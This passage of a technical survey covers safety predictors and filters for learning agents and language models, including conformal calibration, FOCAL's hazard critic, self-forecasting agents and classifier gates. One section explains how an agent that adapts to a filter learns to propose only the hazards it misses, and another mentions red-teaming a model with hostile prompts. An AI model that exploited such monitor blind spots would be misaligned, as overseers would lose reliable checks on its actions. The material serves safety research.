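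The researchers repeated the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each cycle they generated new answers, had people label them, trained the reward and cost models, and then trained the language model against both. This resembles DAgger because the labels cover the answers the current model produces.

From the second cycle, researchers also attacked the model with prompts meant to produce harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set. These attacks serve the same purpose as a second policy that seeks out violations, but the failures do much less damage, because researchers can label a harmful answer and keep it in the laboratory, whereas a robot that drives off a ledge is damaged. The main expense is human labelling, which every cycle requires again.

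It is hard to tell how much the fresh labels contribute. Each cycle changes the prompts, the answers, both scoring models and the language model, so an improvement from one cycle to the next doesn't by itself show that the cost model had been out of date. A useful comparison would be to repeat all three cycles with the first cost model unchanged and have people judge the final answers.

Two related works do not test the effect of updating a cost model during training. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that training lowered the predicted cost of a model's answers to hostile prompts, but it scored those answers with a static cost model. If the language model trained against that same cost model, part of the drop could come from answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests a stricter way of using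 a cost model, which aims to guarantee that the finished model meets its harm limit with high probability. But it trains its cost model on preference data from 2023 and scores the test answers with its own trained models.

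## Testing a predictor on the states the agent reaches

Retraining a predictor on fresh data should make it more accurate on the states the agent now reaches. Designers can check this only by testing the predictor on those states, with the current agent in control.

A useful test measures missed hazards, false alarms and calibration separately, and repeats all three for rare regions and for regions with high reward. Suppose the ledge robot's current policy passes through 10,000 states, of which 100 are dangerous. Ninety of these are on a familiar stretch and ten are on a new stretch where the reward is highest. The predictor misses two hazards on the familiar stretch and eight on the new one, and raises 100 false alarms. Its accuracy is 98.9% and it misses 10% of hazards overall, but it misses 80% on the new stretch, where the reward will draw the robot. Calibration can also look good overall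 but be poor on the new stretch. If the predicted risks there add up to two falls and the robot falls eight times, the predictor underestimates the risk by a factor of four.

The precision of a missed-hazard rate depends on the number of hazards in the test, however many safe states the test also contains. If a predictor misses 3 of 30 hazards, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Counting the robot's falls is not enough to calculate the rate, because when a filter blocks a hazardous action, there is no outcome to count. In a simulator, designers can copy the state and run the blocked action in the copy, but they usually can't do this on a real robot.

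### The errors of FOCAL's critic

Keswani and colleagues tested the safety predictor in FOCAL, their method for learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset, on the states the current agent reaches. At every step, FOCAL's policy generates 16 candidate actions, and the predictor, called the hazard critic, discards those it predicts will lead to a violation. The agent executes the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or the least hazardous candidate if none remains. The researchers compared the critic's prediction for every executed action with what followed. They counted a step as unsafe if the agent broke a safety rule at that step or later in the episode.

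| Simulated task | Missed hazards | False alarms | "Safe" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | undefined | 9.2% | 100% |
| SwimmerVelocity | undefined | 20.3% | 100% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |

On DroneRun, the critic missed a quarter of the unsafe steps, but its "safe" verdicts were still right 94.4% of the time because most steps were safe. The published rates imply that about 13.5% of steps were unsafe and that the critic's overall accuracy was about 68.5%. A critic that called every step safe would have had a higher accuracy, about 86.5%, while catching none of the unsafe steps.

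The missed-hazard rate is the fraction of unsafe steps that the critic passed. On AntVelocity and SwimmerVelocity the agent took no unsafe steps, so the rate is 0/0, which is undefined rather than 0%. The critic may have been excellent, or the policy may have avoided danger without its help. If the 20,000 steps in each task came from the study's usual 20 evaluation episodes, the 3/*n* bound still allows a violation in up to about 15% of episodes.

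The false-alarm rates also cover only executed actions, and an executed action carries a warning only if the critic rejected all 16 candidates. Candidates that it rejected at other steps never ran, so nobody knows how many of them were safe. The CarCircle error rates also conflict with the study's main results, which list an average cost of zero for that task. Either the error rates come from different runs or one of the figures is wrong.

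### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Keswani and colleagues measured the critic's errors with its threshold already in place. In conformal calibration, which Mootz and colleagues used for their maze filters, designers first decide what share of hazards the filter may miss. With 19 held-out hazards, it works as follows:

1. Collect hazards that the predictor did not train on. Here there are $N = 19$.
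2. Sort them by predicted risk, from lowest to highest. Suppose the list begins 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, $\varepsilon$. Here it is 10%.
4. Calculate $k = \varepsilon(N+1)$, rounded down. Here $k = 2$.
5. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. The filter warns whenever the predicted risk is 0.15 or more.

If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It scores below 0.15 only if it takes one of the two lowest places, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but a poor predictor gets a low threshold and raises many false alarms, which the rule does not limit.

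With fewer than nine hazards, $k$ is zero, and only a permanent warning would meet the 10% limit. The limit holds only on average over the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With 19 hazards, the resulting threshold has about an 8% chance of missing more than 20% of new hazards.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* to warn test pilots, who fly risky manoeuvres on aircraft whose exact handling is still uncertain. In their simulation, a flight becomes unsafe when sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the warning has to come a quarter of a second earlier. A linear model predicts the aircraft's motion that far ahead from the last three readings. The system then scores the prediction against recorded flights, taking the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest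 safe one, so a low score means danger. The warning threshold comes from 50 simulated flights that became unsafe.

The researchers built the monitor from ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen limit across the range they tried. The monitor raised fewer alarms on safe flights than versions that skipped the prediction step or used only the current acceleration. Only a hand-made score based on the predicted acceleration matched or beat it, and that score requires a safety limit simple enough to check in flight.

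The simulated pilots did not react to the warnings. Every flight used the same rudder inputs, so the calibration and test flights came from the same source, as the guarantee requires. Feldman and colleagues leave reactive pilots for future work.

### When the agent learns from the filter

The guarantee can fail once the agent adapts to the filter. Suppose the robot proposes 100 dangerous actions, and the filter blocks 90 and misses 10, as designed. The blocked actions earn nothing, so the robot learns to stop proposing them. The other 10 often earn a reward before anything goes wrong, so it keeps proposing those. The filter now misses every dangerous action the robot proposes. The miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%, even though the predictor and threshold are unchanged, because the hazards no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration hazards.

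Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call one form of this problem *feedback covariate shift*. In their main example, an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose new ones. The old measurements influence which proteins come next, but they don't change how well any given protein works. The correction gives each calibration example an importance weight,

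$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ are the chances that the new and the old process choose input $x$.

In the example with 19 hazards, suppose the current agent visits the place of the lowest-scoring hazard eight times as often as the old policy did, relative to the other places. That hazard gets a weight of 8, and the other 18 get a weight of 1 each. A new hazard gets the weight of its own place. The new hazard and the calibration hazards below the threshold may together make up at most 10% of the total weight.

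For a new hazard in an ordinary place, the total is 27, so the 10% limit is 2.7. The new hazard uses 1 of that. Adding the lowest-scoring hazard would bring the amount to 9, which is over the limit, so the threshold has to drop from 0.15 to 0.08. In the place the agent now visits often, the new hazard alone makes up 8 of 34, or 24%, so no threshold can meet the limit and the filter has to warn regardless of the predicted risk.

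This simple version works if the designers keep the calibration data separate from the training data. Otherwise, the weights also have to reflect how leaving each example out of training would have changed the agent's choices, which can require training many models.

The correction requires three conditions that often hold for an engineer designing proteins but often fail for a robot. First, someone must know or estimate the ratio $w(x)$. This is easier for the engineer, who chose the procedure that proposes proteins, than for a robot, because the states a robot reaches also depend on how the world responds. Second, the old process must have had some chance of producing every input the new one produces, so the correction can't cover states the random policy could never reach. Third, the relationship between input and outcome must stay the same. This can fail for a safety critic even if the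 world doesn't change, because whether the agent fails later depends on its current policy.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the approach extends in theory to any data distribution. They call the most general version exceedingly impractical to compute, but derive practical versions for several kinds of shift that an agent causes.

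These corrections assume that someone has already fixed the new policy. If designers instead estimate the risk of several policies and deploy the boldest one that looks safe, the optimizer's curse applies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make this choice part of the calibration. They start with a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is acceptable and an improved but untested policy $\pi$, and combine them:

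$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid s) \propto \min\left(\pi(a\mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\right)$$

Suppose the old policy turns towards the drop 5% of the time and the new one 60% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, the formula caps the turn towards the drop at 10% and leaves the turn towards the wall at 40%. These are then rescaled to add up to 100%, so the robot turns towards the drop 20% of the time.

The algorithm raises $\beta$ in steps. At each step it reweights the old records to estimate the combined policy's risk, and adds a worst-case allowance for the next case. It stops before the estimate exceeds the designers' limit. The expected loss is then at most that limit plus a term that grows with how much $\beta$ would change if one calibration record were different.

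In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates protein design. Without the method, the share of its proposals that broke the design rules rose above 80%. The method let the researchers control this share directly. Limiting it to somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

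The method needs an acceptable starting policy, action probabilities that the system can calculate, and situations that come from a fixed distribution. A robot on a ledge doesn't meet the last condition, because each action determines the next state. Treating a whole run as a single action would meet it, but the ratios would multiply along the run, like the importance weights of Yang and colleagues, and a few records could dominate the estimate.

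*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with whole runs directly. In its running example, a car plans around a pedestrian who reacts to it, and keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. After each batch of runs, the algorithm recalibrates the radius, then widens it by the maximum distance the next change of plan could shift the pedestrian's path. If the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres and the new plan could shift the path by at most 0.3 metres, the car plans with a radius of 1.5 metres. The method requires a starting radius that is already safe and a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. If a small change of plan could make the pedestrian turn back instead of crossing, a useful limit may not exist.

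### Predictions that change the outcome

Even a test on the states the agent reaches can mislead if the agent acts on the prediction before the outcome is known. Suppose the predictor correctly estimates that a robot crossing an icy patch at normal speed has a 40% risk of falling. The robot responds by slowing down sharply and crosses the patch 50 times without falling. The estimate now looks far too high, and retraining on these records could remove the warning that kept the robot from falling.

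The same thing can happen in FOCAL's test. When the critic rejects every candidate, the agent takes the least hazardous one, and if that avoids a violation, the test counts the rejection as a false alarm. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates reflect the agent's later actions as well as the critic.

A harmful prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, which is harder to notice because the predictor still scores well. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2023) shows that once doctors use a medical prediction model, it can harm patients and still predict well.

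Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and 60 of the first group and 30 of the second die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts risks of 60% and 30%. The doctors conclude that treatment is mostly wasted on the first group and withhold it from the next 100 such patients, of whom 90 die. A common score for such models is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.81, although 30 more patients have died.

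A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 60% and the hospital observed 90%. But the hospital could easily conclude that the model was too optimistic. Retraining it would raise the prediction to 90% and make withholding treatment look even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for their decisions, because using it has changed nothing.

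A safety filter could do similar harm by braking so hard at a harmless bump that the robot skids and falls. Its warning would then look correct in the records. Designers can detect both kinds of error by comparing runs where the filter acts with runs where it only records its predictions. On a real robot, though, letting the filter only record risks the falls it is meant to prevent.

### Agents that predict their own failure

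An agent can also be its own predictor. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained language-model agents to state at every step how likely they were to complete their task. Failed attempts were harmless, so the study is about predicting failure in general, not danger.

The training reward for a stated confidence $c$ was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent maximizes its average reward by honestly stating its chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 80% earns 0.48.

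In the offline version, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on recordings of its own runs from before training, in three text environments. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld (household chores), from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (text adventures) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (online shopping). A simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned more than the effects of step number and output length.

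The offline test also used recordings of the untrained agent, so it could not measure how well the confidence works in states the trained agent reaches. One result suggests that this matters. Before training, the agent's certainty about its choice of words predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, that certainty had an AUROC of 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, below the 0.5 of a random guess, so the agent tended to be surer of its words when it was failing.

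In the online version, the agent acted in ALFWorld and learned from its own attempts. The table compares the untrained agent, a control agent that earned its extra reward only for stating a confidence in the right format, and agents trained with four variants of the outcome-based reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate.

| Measure | Untrained | Format only | Outcome-based |
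|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |

Hathidara says that much of the large drop in calibration error came from learning the overall share of steps that belong to successful attempts. That share was only 5.7%, because failed attempts last longer, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have almost no calibration error. The AUROC and the success rate of the most confident steps are better evidence of foresight, and they improved by much less.

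The agent also learned mostly which tasks it usually fails, rather than how to tell when a particular attempt is going wrong, which a safety filter must do. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the *same* task in ALFWorld, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after it, with no detectable change. In TextWorld, online training did improve the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task in the first few steps.

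The offline and online gains are not directly comparable, because the tests covered different steps and different agents' behaviour. In both versions, the stated confidence did not stop or change any action. Hathidara calculated the benefit of selecting confident steps after the attempts had finished, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an agent learned while a filter acted on its forecasts.

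### Eighteen classifiers as gates

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested classifiers as gates on a program that changes itself. The program was a neural network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. At each step it generated a random change to its parameters, and a classifier accepted or rejected the change. Only about 19% of the changes to a safe network left it safe.

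Scrivens required that, over an unlimited number of steps, the expected total of unsafe changes a gate accepts stay finite and the expected total of safe changes it accepts grow without limit. All 18 configurations failed, including three gates built for this task, which ran for 500 steps.

| Gate | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Retrained every 50 steps | 2% | 1% |
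| With an adaptive safety boundary | 9% | 5% |

The retrained gate ended up rejecting every proposal. The other 15 configurations combined standard classifiers with three ways of describing the controller. Two deep networks classified every training example correctly, but when tested on new proposals, they accepted safe changes only about 1.25 times as often as unsafe ones.

The failure of all 18 is weaker evidence against classifiers in general. Any gate with a fixed error rate above zero fails the first condition, even if it accepts only one unsafe change in a billion, because its expected number of errors grows without limit. Scrivens's formula for a limited number of steps is more informative. If the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes are two standard deviations apart, the best possible gate allowed one false acceptance in 500 steps can still accept 19% of safe changes. At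 half a standard deviation, it can accept less than 1%. In three further simulated robots, the measured separation was below a tenth of a standard deviation, so those tasks were very hard for any classifier. The main theorems in the companion paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), also assume that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same, which may not be true of a self-improving system. An extension covers changing distributions under stricter conditions.

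Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a *ball verifier*. It starts from a controller that has passed a safety test with margin $m$, such as its smallest distance from an obstacle. If a change of size 1 in the parameters can alter the robot's path by at most $L$, every controller whose parameters are within $m/L$ of the original's must also be safe. With $m = 0.326$ and $L = 44.6$, this radius is 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes in the main run, and none was unsafe.

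Those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. At the classifiers' scale, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one change in a million. $L$ was also an estimate in this run, and the bound Scrivens could prove for this system would have cut the permitted distance to about 0.003.

To make larger changes, the verifier moves in stages, with a full safety test after each. Ten stages improved the controller's performance by about 10%. In a version with a simulated arm and obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and in one of five repetitions the verifier accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

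The guarantee also covers only the situations in the safety test. Scrivens applied the method to fine-tuning a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, with ten hostile prompts as the safety test, and found no violations. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of the 49 full tests, and the finished model did not pass.
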